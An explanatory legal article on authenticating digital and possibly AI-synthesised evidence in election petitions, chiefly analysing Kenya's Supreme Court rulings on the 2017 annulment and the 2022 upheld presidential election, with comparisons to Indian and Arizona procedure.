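# How courts can authenticate evidence in disputed elections when recordings and documents can be synthesised

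## What does a court hearing a disputed election have to decide, and on what evidence?

An election petition, which Americans usually call an election contest, asks a court to set aside or change a declared election result. The petitioner is often the losing candidate, though the law seldom requires this. In India, any candidate or anyone entitled to vote at the election may petition the High Court, according to Indian Kanoon's *Section 81 in The Representation of the People Act, 1951*. Any Arizona voter may contest the result for a state office, according to Counsel Stack's *Ariz. Rev. Stat. Ann. § 16-672*. Kenya's highest court, the Supreme Court, has exclusive jurisdiction over disputes about presidential elections, as its *Jurisdiction of the Court* explains. The respondents are the declared winner and, in some countries, the body that ran the election, such as Kenya's Independent Electoral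 and Boundaries Commission.

If the petition succeeds, the court usually annuls the election. Some courts can go further, and in Arizona a judge who finds that another candidate had the most legal votes must declare that candidate elected.

Petitioners usually argue that somebody broke the rules and that the breach affected the result. Whether they must prove both depends on the country and the breach. In India, *Section 100 in The Representation of the People Act, 1951* (Indian Kanoon) makes a corrupt practice by the winning candidate a sufficient ground on its own, while other grounds require that the breach "materially" affected the result. Informing Democracy, an American non-profit, lists Arizona's grounds as including misconduct by election boards, bribery, illegal votes and a miscount that would have changed the outcome. Kenya's Supreme Court annulled the 2017 presidential election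 chiefly because of how officials had handled and transmitted the results. A recording or computer record may show that an official broke a rule, but to show an effect on the result, a petitioner generally needs the numbers on the forms that polling staff signed.

### The deadlines

A petitioner challenging a presidential election in Kenya has seven days from the declaration of the result to file the petition, together with witnesses' sworn statements (affidavits). Kenya Law's *The Supreme Court (Presidential Election Petition) Rules* (2017) sets out the rest of the timetable. The petitioner must serve the papers on the respondents within 24 hours, the respondents have four days to answer, and the petitioner has one more day to reply. On the eighth day after filing, the judges hold a conference to settle which issues are in dispute, and the hearing follows at once, on affidavits and written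 argument. The court must decide within fourteen days of filing. Its decision is final, though it may give its reasons up to three weeks later. If the judges only learn at the conference that a recording is in dispute, at most six days remain for anyone to examine it.

*Kenya proposes 21-day timeline for presidential election petitions* (Ngio, 2024) reports that in October 2024 a parliamentary committee backed the judiciary's request for 21 days instead of 14 to decide these petitions. The limit was still 14 days in November 2026, with seven days allowed for filing, according to allAfrica's *Kenya* (2026). The same news report says the Supreme Court's judges prepared for the August 2027 election at a two-day training course that covered artificial intelligence and the evaluation of electoral evidence.

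Arizona's deadlines are nearly as short. Under the Arizona Legislature's *16-673. Statement of contest; verification; filing*, a voter has five days to file after the state completes its canvass (the official compilation of the count) and declares the result. The Arizona Legislature's *16-676. Time for hearing contest; continuance; findings of the court; judgment* then requires a hearing within ten days of filing, allows a postponement of no more than five days, and gives the court five days after the parties finish to file its findings. The court therefore has at most twenty days from filing, plus the length of the hearing. To start a contest, the voter only has to swear that they believe the allegations are true. But they must produce evidence almost immediately, and Informing Democracy notes that courts have readily dismissed contests filed without any.

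An Indian petitioner has 45 days from the election to collect material, have it tested and file the petition, more than six times as long as a Kenyan petitioner.

### What the parties put before the judges

Judges in these systems decide on the evidence the parties bring and do not look for their own. The Supreme Court of Kenya called courts "blind" in this sense in *Odinga & 16 others v Ruto & 10 others* (2022), its judgment upholding that year's presidential election. Much of the parties' evidence is now digital, and some of it may be synthetic media, meaning images, audio, video or documents that someone has generated or altered with AI. A deepfake is synthetic media that someone passes off as a genuine recording.

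Three technical terms come up whenever a party offers a digital file.

A **hash** is a short code that a program computes from a file. One common method, SHA-256, turns a file of any size into 64 characters. Changing a single digit in a scanned document produces a new hash that will, for practical purposes, never match the old one. If an official publishes the hash of a scan on election night, anyone can check months later whether the file in court is the same file. The check cannot show whether the scan was forged or altered before the official computed the hash.

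**Metadata** is data stored with a file about how the file was made, such as the time, the device and the software. It is useful, but ordinary software can rewrite it.

**Chain of custody** is the record of who held an item, and when, from its creation to the courtroom. A gap in the record leaves a period when nobody can vouch for the item, but it does not prove tampering.

The most important items in an election case are the result forms, the signed papers on which polling officials record a count. In Kenya the officer in charge of each polling station fills in a Form 34A by hand and photographs it with an electronic kit, which converts the picture to a PDF and sends it to the election commission's server for display on a public website. Judges and parties therefore mostly look at an image. A scanned form can be fabricated as easily as a video, and probably more easily, since it is one still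 picture of handwriting, signatures and a stamp. A forger with an image generator can make hundreds, each in different handwriting. Forging a scan does not put a matching paper form in the ballot box, so the original remains the best check. But Kenya had 46,231 polling stations in 2022, and within fourteen days the court's registrar could examine the originals from only a sample of them.

A server log is a computer's automatic record of who connected to it and what they did. Petitioners want logs to show that an intruder got in, and election bodies offer them to show that nobody did. A log is plain text, and a language model can write thousands of lines of it with plausible times and addresses. Who holds the log matters more than how it looks, because often the only copy belongs to the party whose conduct is in question. The best outside test is to compare the log with records that other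 people hold. Kenya's 2022 results travelled over private connections provided by three mobile phone companies, so an invented log might have had to match data that the election commission did not control.

Even without AI, a party can use the older method of presenting genuine polling-station footage of ballot-stuffing with the wrong date or place. AI can also generate a scene from a written description or alter real footage, for instance by removing a person or changing the on-screen clock. A full day's recording from a fixed camera is harder to fake than a short phone clip, because a forger has to make many hours of video consistent with each other and with any other recordings of the same events.

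Synthesis has probably weakened leaked audio more than any other kind of evidence. *Deepfakes in Court* (Gao, Pulice, Subrahmanian and colleagues, 2024) surveyed the tools and found that a commercial service could already clone a particular person's voice from less than a minute of sample audio. Officials who give press briefings leave far more than that in public. Audio also has no picture to check the sound against, and poor phone quality hides flaws that might reveal a fake. Leakers tend to want to stay anonymous, which breaks the chain of custody at the start.

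Screenshots of chats, posts and web pages were already easy to fake, and AI can now quickly produce long conversations in a convincing personal style. A screenshot also loses most of the information that came with the original message, so the phone or account it came from is much better evidence.

Procedural rules do not yet fully cover this range of evidence. Kenya's presidential petition rules define an electronic document as a text, graphic or spreadsheet and exclude "computer programs or system files". The definition does not mention sound or video, but parties still submit them. In 2022, one witness attached a video clip to an affidavit.

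### The returning officer's voice

Suppose that two days after a close result, a forty-second audio clip begins to circulate on a messaging app. In it, a voice very like that of the returning officer, the official in charge of the constituency's count, tells staff to change the figures on the forms from several polling stations. The losing candidate files a petition that relies on the clip. The officer denies saying the words and calls the clip an AI fake. Whoever first shared it will not come forward, and nobody has produced the phone that made the recording.

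The candidate has to get over three separate hurdles.

Authentication means showing that the clip is what the candidate says it is, a recording of this officer speaking to staff during the count. A clerk who was in the room could do that by swearing that they heard the words.

Admissibility is whether the court may consider the clip at all. A court can exclude even an authentic clip, for example because the candidate filed it too late. An American federal judge may also exclude relevant evidence if the danger of unfair prejudice substantially outweighs its value as proof. Conversely, a court can admit a clip without being sure that it is real. *Deepfakes in Court* describes the American test for authenticity as a low bar, because the party offering an item only has to show that it is more likely than not what that party claims it is.

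Weight is how much the clip counts once the court has admitted it. A genuine recording may still carry little weight. The officer might have been telling staff to correct an adding-up mistake, or the staff might have refused. If the signed paper forms all match the declared totals, the order did not change the count, even if it was improper.

American trial procedure often has the judge decide admissibility and a jury decide weight. In a Kenyan presidential petition or an Arizona contest, the court makes the findings itself, so the judges who decide whether to disregard a clip have already heard it. The clip may still influence them. *Deepfakes in Court* cites psychological research on the "continued influence effect", in which false information continues to compete in memory with its correction. The article discusses this as a risk for jurors. Judges have more practice at disregarding evidence,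 but the mechanism as described is not specific to jurors.

### Who has to prove what, and how firmly

The legal burden is the duty to prove the case as a whole, and in an election petition it stays with the petitioner throughout. The evidential burden is the duty to produce evidence on a particular point, and it can move. In the Kenyan case decided in 2022, the petitioners attacked the integrity of the voters' register, in which an auditor had found gaps. The judges held that the petitioners' sworn evidence was enough to shift the evidential burden to the commission. The commission then explained how it had repaired the register. The petitioners still carried the legal burden and had nothing to contradict this explanation, so their challenge to the register failed.

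The standard of proof is how convinced the court must be. Ordinary civil cases require that a claim be more likely than not, and criminal cases require proof beyond reasonable doubt. The Supreme Court of Kenya uses a standard between the two for election petitions. However, it requires proof beyond reasonable doubt for allegations of criminal or near-criminal conduct and for claims about the numerical conditions for winning outright, such as the rule that a president needs more than half of all votes cast. In 2022, outside lawyers' groups showed the judges that other countries set the standard differently, but the judges declined to change theirs.

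The standard for the whole case is separate from the test for admitting a single item. A court may admit the returning officer's clip on fairly thin proof and still find that the petition falls well short of the standard. The general rules above do not settle the harder question of which side should have to produce evidence about the clip once the officer calls it fake.

### Two ways to be wrong

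A court can accept a fake as genuine or reject a genuine item as fake. *Deepfakes in Court* starts from these two errors, and both are unusually serious in election cases. Judges may annul an honest election and send a whole country back to the polls because they believed a fabricated clip, or confirm in office someone who did not win because they disbelieved a genuine one. In Kenya, no higher court can correct either mistake.

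An audio deepfake much like the invented clip circulated two days before Slovakia's 2023 election. In it, the candidate Michal Šimečka seemed to discuss rigging the vote. He had almost no way to answer it, because Slovak rules forbid statements by candidates in the last 48 hours before an election. If a losing candidate filed a similar clip with a petition, the judges, unlike voters, could demand the phone and question the witnesses, if they had time.

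Convincing fakes make it easier for people to dismiss genuine recordings that incriminate them, an advantage known as the liar's dividend. A returning officer recorded giving an improper order would once have had to claim that the voice was an impersonator's or that someone had cut the tape. Now the officer can say the recording was made with AI, which is also what an innocent officer would say about a fake. If a court demands more proof before it believes any recording, it will be fooled by fewer fakes, but more guilty officials will escape blame.

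## Why did Kenya's Supreme Court annul the 2017 presidential election?

Kenyans voted on 8 August 2017. Three days later the chairperson of the election commission declared President Uhuru Kenyatta re-elected with 8,203,290 votes, against 6,762,224 for Raila Odinga. Odinga and his running mate, Kalonzo Musyoka, filed a petition on 18 August. On 1 September the Supreme Court annulled the election by four votes to two and ordered a new one within 60 days. A seventh judge was hospitalised during the hearings and took no part in the decision, according to The Standard's *Judge terms nullification of Uhuru's re-election political*.

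The judges at first announced only the outcome, in *Odinga & another v Independent Electoral and Boundaries Commission & 2 others* (2017), because the fourteen-day limit left no time to write their reasons. The majority gave its reasons later in September, in the Supreme Court of Kenya's *Presidential Petition No. 1 of 2017* (2017). It found that the commission had declared a result before it held all the polling stations' forms, and had then disobeyed an order to open the computer records that could have been used to check that result. The majority did not find that anyone had hacked the results, or that Odinga had won.

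### The route from polling station to declaration

In each of the 40,883 polling stations, the presiding officer counted the votes in front of the candidates' agents and filled in a self-carbonating Form 34A, which made six copies at once. The officer also typed the figures into the electronic kit, which was to send them with a photograph of the form to the constituency and national tallying centres. At the constituency centre, a returning officer added up the Forms 34A on a Form 34B. The chairperson added up the Forms 34B on a single Form 34C and declared the winner.

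Section 39(1C) of the Elections Act required the commission to send the results electronically, verify them at the national centre and publish the forms online. After a disputed presidential count in 2007 led to violence that killed more than 1,000 people, the official inquiry had recommended a secure electronic system for sending in results. Parliament tightened the law after the system used in 2013 worked badly.

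The image of the paper form is more useful to a court the earlier it leaves the polling station. If the national centre receives it soon after the count, anyone who later swaps the form or changes the constituency total creates a mismatch that others can find. Without that image, a judge can assess a paper form that arrived days later only by its signatures, stamp and printing.

### What the petitioners alleged

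Odinga's side said that intruders or insiders had manipulated the system. They noted that results had begun to appear within about ten minutes of the polls closing, and said that Kenyatta's lead had stayed near 11 percentage points, which they took as a sign that a formula had set it. The commission replied that some stations had ten voters or fewer and could count their votes in minutes, and that the lead had ranged from about 9 to 25 points. Even a steady lead would be weak evidence of fraud, because the running percentages change less as more stations report.

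The petitioners also alleged that 14,078 paper forms had fatal defects, such as missing names, stamps or signatures, the same handwriting on forms from different stations, or the names of stations that did not officially exist. One of their witnesses examined about 5,000 Forms 34A and swore that the copies agents had received at polling stations differed seriously from the versions on the commission's website. The commission denied the defects and attributed any discrepancies to mistakes by tired officials.

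The majority thought the electoral commission had not satisfactorily explained a discrepancy in the vote totals. Officials gave each voter all the ballot papers at once, yet 15,558,038 people had apparently voted for a president and only 15,098,646 for a governor. The difference of 459,392 was about a third of Kenyatta's margin.

The petitioners also filed transcripts of a video in which, they said, Kenyatta threatened local chiefs who had not supported him. Kenyatta's lawyer accepted that Kenyatta had warned the chiefs, but said he had told them, as public servants, not to campaign for anyone. The two sides therefore disagreed about what his words meant, and the court found no misconduct by Kenyatta.

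The most damaging evidence was the commission's own letters. On 14 August, three days after the declaration, its chief executive wrote that it could supply all the Forms 34B immediately but was "not able to supply form 34As at the moment". The next day it admitted that it lacked authentic Forms 34A from 5,015 polling stations, which the judges said represented up to 3.5 million votes. That figure looks like an upper limit, since it implies about 700 votes per station and the average station had about 480 registered voters. But even if those stations were of average size and had the national turnout, they would account for about 1.9 million votes, more than the winning margin of 1.44 million.

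### The order for access and scrutiny

On 25 August the petitioners asked the court to let their experts make forensic copies of the kits and servers, read the source code and question staff at Safran, the French company linked to the kits. They also asked for login records, the location of every kit, certified photocopies of the original forms from every station, and a reading device to tell fake forms from genuine ones.

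The respondents called this a fishing expedition for evidence that the petitioners should have gathered before filing. Kenyatta's technology witness estimated that compliance would take 14 days because the logs alone ran to about 100,000 pages. Kenyatta's lawyers and the commission's lawyers said that meaningful access to the software would take at least three weeks, but the court had less than four days left.

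In its ruling of 28 August 2017 in *Odinga & another v Independent Electoral and Boundaries Commission & 2 others*, the court agreed to order only what was practicable, reasonable and helpful. It refused access to Safran, which was abroad and not a party. It refused unrestricted access to devices and software, to protect passwords, server locations and the future security of the system. It also refused to let the petitioners file new affidavits about what they found, because the respondents would have had no time to answer.

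The court gave both the petitioners and Kenyatta read-only access, with a right to copy, to the trail of logins to the servers and results databases, the log of administrators' access to the public website, details of firewalls and security tests, and the location of each kit from 5 to 11 August. They could also have the reading device, certified photocopies of the original paper forms, and the scanned forms as the kits had sent them. The scanned forms addressed the petitioners' worry that the paper forms the commission brought to court might not match what the kits had transmitted.

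The registrar, the court's senior administrator, supervised the examination of the paper forms. Her staff gave priority to the polling stations that the petitioners' witnesses had listed. One of the court's IT officers and two independent experts, Professors Joseph Sevilla and Elijah Omwenga, supervised access to the technology. The court let each main party send two agents to watch, and later raised the limit to five. Both teams had to report by 5 pm on 29 August, the day after the ruling.

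### What the commission gave and what it withheld

The experts reported that the commission was reluctant to comply. The majority listed the gaps:

| The court ordered access to | The commission provided |
|---|---|
| Records of logins to the servers and results databases, and of administrators' access to the public website | Logs already downloaded to a hard disk, whose source it refused to disclose |
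| Firewall details, without the software version | No internal firewall settings, on the ground that disclosure would weaken security |
| Certified copies of certificates from tests in which specialists try to break in | Uncertified documents |
| The location of each kit from 5 to 11 August | The positions of the polling stations |
| Lists of the kits and where it had assigned them | Lists that left unclear which kits it had used |
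| Agreements with technical partners, and a list of the interfaces through which partners exchanged data | The agreements without the list |
| Scanned Forms 34A and 34B, with a right to copy | A chance to view them without copying, two hours before the hearing closed |

The logs on the hard disk may have been genuine, but nobody outside the commission could confirm that they came from its servers. The experts agreed with the petitioners that the commission could have shown this by letting every party read the logs on the live servers. It could also have extracted them in front of the petitioners' agents. Instead, the commission opened a partial live connection at about 3.50 pm on 29 August, seventy minutes before the reports were due, and the logs were not visible through it.

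The late viewing of the scanned forms was no more useful. To see all 40,883 Forms 34A in two hours, the parties would have had to view about 340 a minute, and without copies they could not check the scans against the paper forms afterwards.

The commission had about a day to comply with an order that was very broad because of its opponents' motion, and the respondents had warned that the work would take weeks. Lack of time might explain the incomplete lists, but not why the commission refused to reveal where a hard disk came from. The court had already limited its order to meet the security objection. The majority called the commission's conduct "contumacious disobedience", meaning that it was wilful.

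The two sides disagreed about what made a paper form authentic. The commission said it had printed its forms with watermarks, serial numbers, barcodes, microscopic text and marks visible only under ultraviolet light. When the petitioners pointed to forms without these features, the commission's lawyer replied that no law required them and that the petitioners' agents had signed such forms anyway. An agent's signature is good evidence that a form records the count the agent saw, but a commission that adds security features to stop counterfeiting can hardly treat their absence as irrelevant. The majority concluded that some of the Forms 34B used for the declared result were "of dubious authenticity".

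### How the burden moved

The majority took its rules of proof from the court's judgment on Odinga's unsuccessful petition against the 2013 result. The 2013 court presumed that public bodies act properly, so a petitioner needs "firm and credible evidence" of a breach. Whether the evidential burden then shifts to the other side depends on how well the petitioner meets that standard. At any moment, the burden lies with the side that would lose if nobody produced more evidence.

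Odinga would have lost the 2017 case without evidence, but his side produced the letters of 10 to 14 August, which nobody contradicted. On that evidence alone, a court would conclude that the chairperson had declared a winner before the commission held all the Forms 34A. Because of this evidence, and because the commission had custody of the election records, the majority held that the commission now had to prove it had followed the law, especially in transmitting the results.

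The majority rejected all three of the commission's explanations. The commission said that about 11,000 stations were outside the reach of fast mobile networks. The judges answered that it should have published the network coverage 45 days before the vote, not two, and that officers needed at most a few hours to drive to a signal. The commission's lawyer also argued that a Court of Appeal decision in June 2017 had made constituency results final, so the chairperson could declare the result from the Forms 34B alone. The majority replied that the decision only barred national officials from changing the polling stations' results, and that the officials still had to check them. Finally, the lawyer said that the figures officers typed into the kits were mere "statistics" with no legal status. The judges could not see why those figures should differ from the forms that the same officers had photographed.

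The commission refused to open its servers, so the majority drew an adverse inference, meaning it concluded that the withheld evidence would have gone against the commission. The majority treated this as settled law, citing a 2014 Court of Appeal decision, and said a court has no option but to draw the inference when a party defies a specific order. It added that a commission with nothing to hide would have opened its logs without waiting for an order.

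### Why this was not a finding of hacking

The majority inferred that either someone had broken into the system and interfered with the data, the commission's own officials had interfered with it, or the commission had mishandled the transmission, could not verify the data and would not admit it. The judges did not choose between these possibilities. The third is compatible with a correct result, so the inference could not establish that anyone had altered any votes. The two experts could not establish this either, because they said it was difficult to tell whether hacking had taken place without the firewall settings.

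A firm finding of hacking would also have required stronger proof. The petitioners had asked the court to adopt the ordinary civil standard, as English and Canadian judges do, but it kept the scheme it had set in 2013. Under that scheme, an allegation that someone had criminally altered the results needed proof beyond reasonable doubt, and other allegations had to meet an intermediate standard, which the majority said was higher than the civil one. The difference is less clear than the court suggested, because the majority also said that the allegations must be "more probable to have occurred than not", which is the usual description of the civil standard.

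### Section 83

The majority could annul the election over an unverifiable result only because of how it read section 83 of the Elections Act. Under that section, a court may not void an election for a breach of election law if the election followed the principles of the Constitution and of that law, "or" if the breach did not affect the result. The respondents argued that a petitioner had to prove both a breach of principle and an effect on the result, but the majority held that proof of either was enough.

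The court relied heavily on the word "or" between the two conditions for upholding an election in Kenya's statute. The English statute from which Kenya's descends joins them with "and", and the judges reasoned that "or" gave petitioners two separate grounds. Logically, "or" has the opposite effect, because if either condition is enough to save an election, a petitioner must show that neither was met. The English "and" lets a petitioner win by showing that just one was not met, which was the result Lord Denning reached in *Morgan v Simpson*, a 1974 English case that the Kenyan judges quoted with approval.

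The majority had better arguments. Kenya's Constitution requires a voting system that is accurate, verifiable, secure and transparent, and the petitioners pointed out that an ordinary statute cannot excuse a breach of the Constitution. The court had held in 2014, in *Munya v Kithinji*, that an election that demonstrably violated constitutional principles could be annulled.

To stop trivial errors from overturning elections, the judges required a substantial breach, one that made the election what an English judge had called "a sham or travesty". They acknowledged that they had no evidence that officials had acted unlawfully in registering and identifying voters, or in running the voting and the count. An election with sound voting and counting is hard to call a sham, but the judges reasoned that an election is a process and that the commission must be able to show how it reached the totals.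 Because it could not verify them, the size of Kenyatta's lead was irrelevant.

### The dissents

In her summary dissent, included in the court's report of the 1 September decision, Njoki Ndung'u asked, from an ordinary voter's point of view, whether officials had registered and identified voters properly, let them vote in peace, and counted the votes to the satisfaction of all the parties present. She answered yes to each question. The petitioners had not challenged the results that agents had counted and agreed at polling stations, she wrote, and a fault in transmitting those results could not cancel them. Ndung'u (2017), in *Raila Amolo Odinga v Independent Electoral and Boundaries Commission*, concluded that the problems were neither deliberate nor in bad faith and were outside the voters' control. After reviewing the evidence for her full dissent, she was satisfied that the disputed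 Forms 34A were proper in form and content, according to Nation's *Judge Njoki Ndung'u criticises apex court's majority decision*.

In dissent, Jackton Ojwang argued that by law the election was mainly manual and only partly electronic, so irregularities in the electronic part could not justify annulling all of it. He called much of the evidence the majority adopted "largely unascertained" and said more credible evidence contradicted it. He also relied on the observers who had praised the election. The majority replied, convincingly, that hardly any observers had looked beyond the counting and tallying at polling stations, and the dispute was about what happened afterwards.

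The dissenters' strongest argument is that the paper forms should have settled the count. A hacker who changes a figure on a server cannot change six carbon copies, some of them held by rival parties. If the transmission had failed or the servers were suspect, the court could add up the forms. This also weakens the majority's reason for shifting the burden, because although only the commission held the server logs, other parties had copies of Forms 34A. Where the declared figures were false, the petitioners' agents should have had copies that showed it, and a court might reasonably expect to see them before inferring anything from a missing log.

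The petitioners could answer that they had made such a comparison, using the roughly 5,000 forms their witness examined, and that they disputed the paper forms as well as the servers. The chairperson had declared the result from the Forms 34B, rather than the Forms 34A that the dissenters trusted. The majority distrusted some of the Forms 34B, and the transmitted scans would have been the quickest way to check them. A recount from paper is also reliable only if the form in court is the one that left the polling station. The carbon copies could confirm this for each station, but the registrar had one day to check them.

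## How did the same court test disputed digital records in 2022?

Five years later, the Supreme Court had much more evidence to work with and could compare the website's scans with the paper originals and recounted ballots. Kenyans voted on 9 August 2022, and on 15 August the commission's chairperson declared William Ruto elected with 7,176,141 votes to Raila Odinga's 6,942,930. Ruto had cleared the required half of the valid votes by only about 70,000, and four of the seven commissioners disowned the result.

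Odinga's petition, which the court heard with six others, alleged that someone had intercepted forms on their way to the website and changed the votes, and that outsiders had entered the results system. His witnesses produced server logs as evidence. All seven judges of the Supreme Court of Kenya rejected the petitions on 5 September and gave their reasons three weeks later in *Odinga & 16 others v Ruto & 10 others* (2022).

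Before the hearing, the judges ordered a 48-hour scrutiny under the registrar, with two agents for each party. It covered the main results server, ballot boxes from named polling stations, and certified copies of some forms.

### Forms altered on the way to the website

Two of Odinga's lawyers, Celestine Opiyo and Arnold Oginga, supplied the main exhibits. They swore affidavits attaching Forms 34A that they said party agents had received at polling stations, with figures that differed from those on the website. Across 41 stations, 2,793 votes shown for Odinga on these forms were shown for Ruto on the website, about 68 a station, while the totals were unchanged. At that rate, correcting about 1,020 altered forms would have put Ruto below half the vote.

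Benson Wesonga, another witness for Odinga, swore that the commission had posted more than 11,000 forms on the website in eight minutes one morning. The petitioners took this as a sign of "staging", meaning that somebody had held the forms back to change them. They also noted that the kits photographed forms in colour while the website showed black-and-white PDFs, so something had converted the files.

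The commission's staff answered the last point by showing the parties' agents that the kit itself made the conversion.

To check the figures, the registrar's staff compared the original paper forms from the contested stations with the website images and the certified copies the commission had filed in court. All three were "exactly the same". The staff also recounted the ballots from 47 polling stations, and in 43 of them the recount matched the Form 34A. Of the other four, one had a missing form, one had an addition mistake, and two had single-vote errors that together had left Odinga two votes short.

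If 11,000 of the 46,231 forms had been false, a random sample of 47 stations would have included no false forms about three times in a million. These stations were not chosen at random, but the petitioners had asked for them, presumably because they expected trouble there. They were in different counties from the 41 stations with the disputed copies, so for those 41 the court relied on comparing forms rather than counting ballots.

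Commission officials also disputed the origin of the lawyers' exhibits. They swore that agents at polling stations received carbon copies, which look as if they were written in pencil, and that copies given out at the national centre had the word "copy" printed across the top. The exhibits had neither feature, so the officials concluded that somebody had downloaded the images from the website and changed the numbers. Eric Atuma, an agent for Odinga's own coalition, swore that the form exhibited for his station was not the one he had sent to the party. He produced his copy, which matched the form on the website.

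None of the agents who had supposedly supplied the exhibits swore an affidavit. The judges called the two lawyers' evidence "not only inadmissible, but ... also unacceptable", because the lawyers had sworn to things they had not seen.

Some of the judges' other reasons for rejecting the claim were much weaker than the matching paper forms. They thought the alleged fraud "almost a technological impossibility", since a forger would have needed the turnout at 11,000 stations and would have had to finish in eight minutes. But the petitioners said that the forger had left the totals alone, so would have needed no turnout figures beyond those on the forms, and had held the forms for some time, so needed the eight minutes only to release them. Software can now edit thousands of images quickly, so a court should put little weight on how laborious a forgery would have been.

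Odinga's side had also hired two document examiners, Martin Papa and Susan Wambugu. They reported erasures, alterations, and handwriting that seemed to come from the same person on forms from different stations. The judges set the reports aside because they had already found that the forms given to the examiners were not authentic. A Ruto agent also said that Wambugu had worked from copies.

### Outsiders in the results system

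Smartmatic, a foreign company, had supplied the kits and the results system. The most direct evidence against its staff came from Justus Nyang'aya, one of the four commissioners who had disowned the result. He swore that a man named Gudino Omor had been active on the server from 1 June until after the election, and had taken down results and uploaded new ones. He said 377 other people also had access, and he attached logs.

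The commission's witness, Hilda Kavonga, replied that Omor led Smartmatic's technical team and could access only the company's equipment, not the results system. The registrar's staff then retrieved the server's own logs for 8 to 29 August and sampled them. They found that three user names, one of them "ogudino", had accessed the system between 20 and 28 July, before the vote, but found no suspicious activity by those users in August and no record of deleted files. The judges held that Nyang'aya's logs were "of no probative value" and that an intruder would have left a trail.

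This check was less secure than the comparison of forms, because the commission held the server and someone with administrator rights might be able to edit its logs. The registrar's findings, which the Supreme Court of Kenya quoted, are also ambiguous. Odinga's agents had asked who logged in on 12 August, and the registrar answered that the logs "did not show the users who logged in" that day. This could mean that nobody logged in or that the logs did not identify who did, and the judges did not say which.

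At the hearing, Odinga's lawyer Philip Murgor said that foreigners had entered the system 180 times. According to The Standard's *Supreme battle*, he relied on a document that the court declined to admit. Wambulwa (2022) reported in *Azimio produced false scrutiny report in court* that the commission's lawyer said the logs Murgor displayed were not part of the registrar's report.

Another of Odinga's lawyers, Julie Soweto, showed the judges the website image of the form from Gacharaigu Primary School. The name of Jose Camargo, one of three Venezuelans on Smartmatic's team, appeared in the top corner, and she argued that he had tampered with the form. The commission produced the paper original, which did not have the name. Its lawyer explained that the presiding officer had photographed the form while it lay on top of a register of QR codes that Smartmatic had printed in Camargo's name. The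 judges found this convincing and called Soweto's point "no more than hot air". They could accept the explanation because they had the paper original.

Soweto also showed that two kits in distant stations had the same serial number, although the commission had said each kit was unique. The commission's lawyer blamed the manufacturer and pointed out that the kits had different network addresses. The judges found this explanation plausible without citing any evidence from the manufacturer, and added that the duplicate number could not have changed the result.

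### The hacker's logs

John Githongo, a well-known anti-corruption whistleblower, swore the affidavit on which much of Odinga's case depended. He attached a video interview with a young man whose face and voice were obscured. The man said that an aide to Ruto had hired him and others to intercept and alter Forms 34A. Githongo also attached what looked like server logs, with transaction numbers, times, user names and network addresses. Wesonga analysed these logs in his own affidavits and said that an account in the chairperson's name had deleted and replaced files.

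Ruto's witnesses recognised the logs. Eric Mulei Kitetu compared them with some that Makau Mutua, a spokesperson for Odinga's campaign, had posted on Twitter about the 2017 election, and found similar entries, including a date in 2017. He also tried to log in to the commission's platform, and concluded from what he saw that somebody had made the six exhibits by typing data into a screenshot of a failed login. The spacing, time format and file names also differed from the commission's.

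A week after his first affidavit, Githongo swore another withdrawing the logs. Citizen Digital's *John Githongo says he was given 'demo screenshots'* reports his claim to have learned that they were only screenshots, a "DEMO" of how someone could manipulate the server. He insisted that he had passed on exactly what the young man gave him. The judges called his withdrawal and explanation "outright dishonesty" and examined the logs anyway. They concluded that some of the logs in the case came from 2017 or were "outright forgeries".

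The judges did not need to know whether the video was genuine. The young man did not testify, so Githongo could only repeat what somebody else had told him (hearsay). The man also claimed that his team had altered the results for some county governors in the same way, but officials do not send governors' results electronically. The judges said this alone should have cast serious doubt on him.

### Checking an exhibit against independent records

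In their best reasoning, the judges took an exhibit that described an event, such as a count at a school, and looked for disagreement with other records that the same event must have left. A count leaves ballots, a paper form, carbon copies held by rivals and a public image. Nobody had to examine pixels or compression, as forensic experts do with media files. The method would have exposed an AI-generated form in the same way, however realistic it looked.

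Comparing a disputed record with other records works best when different parties hold them. Atuma's copy was strong evidence because he belonged to the side alleging fraud. The mobile phone companies that carried the results also gave the commission connection records, and its technology director said these showed no unknown numbers.

Copies of a false original will also agree with one another. If a presiding officer writes a wrong total at the polling station, the carbon copies, the scan and the website will all show the same wrong total, and only a recount will reveal the error. If someone has added ballots to the box, even a recount may match the recorded total.

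Whoever forged the records in 2022 made the judges' work easier by reusing old data, a mistake that a language model would have let them avoid. A court could still look for each entry on the real server, but the case would then depend on whether the server's log was complete.

A private conversation is the hardest case. Suppose the returning officer in the invented clip told staff to change the forms and they refused. The forms and ballots would all agree whether or not the officer had said it. Phone records and witnesses might place the officer in the room, which would show that the conversation was possible but not what was said. This may not matter much in a Kenyan presidential petition, since an order that nobody followed would rarely justify annulling a national election. It matters far more where a candidate's misconduct alone can void an election, as with corrupt practices in India.

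### What the commission held back

The judges wrote that the commission had refused only to reveal who held the administrators' passwords. But The Standard reported that, according to the registrar's report, the commission had also refused to give the petitioners' agents a forensic image of the server that held Form 34C, the national tally, despite a court order. A forensic image is a complete copy of a computer's storage that examiners can search for deleted files and altered logs.

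The commission cited security. It instead let the agents query the live server under supervision and gave the court an image on 1 September, the last day of the scrutiny, according to the part of the registrar's report quoted in Capital FM's *Murgor*. The court's order for passwords and user lists was subject to security concerns, but its order for server access, as quoted in the judgment, had no such exception. Willis Otieno, a lawyer for another group of petitioners, complained that a letter from Smartmatic had overridden the Supreme Court.

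The court drew an adverse inference in 2017 from the commission's refusal to open its servers, but it drew none in 2022. The difference is defensible, because the agents had real access to a live server for the whole exercise. An inference from the missing forensic image would also have had to outweigh the ballots and paper forms, which supported the declared result. But the judges went too far when they said that any other access "would not have been of use", because they also recommended separate servers for elections so that a court could take forensic images without breaching agreements with third parties.

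The judges also quickly dismissed a complaint about duplicate forms. The commission had printed a second set of Forms 34A and agreed with the parties to keep it sealed. According to Genga (2022), the registrar reported that officials had used the second set in nine of the places selected for the recount and could not produce it in six. Spare genuine blank forms are a serious risk because anyone who fills one in has a false form with the right watermark and security printing. The judges held that the petitioners had not proved the irregularity, because the results matched the ballots. That match shows that the spare forms did not change the result in the boxes examined, but not whether officials broke the agreement.

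### The witnesses, and the 2027 election

The judges reminded lawyers that swearing to falsehoods and presenting fabricated evidence are crimes, and that a lawyer who does so risks contempt of court and the lasting distrust of judges. But their final orders did not refer anyone for prosecution or professional discipline, and each side paid its own costs.

The judges also recommended that only the commission's staff have access to the results servers during an election, except where outside access was absolutely necessary. They again asked for more than fourteen days to decide a presidential petition, so far without success.

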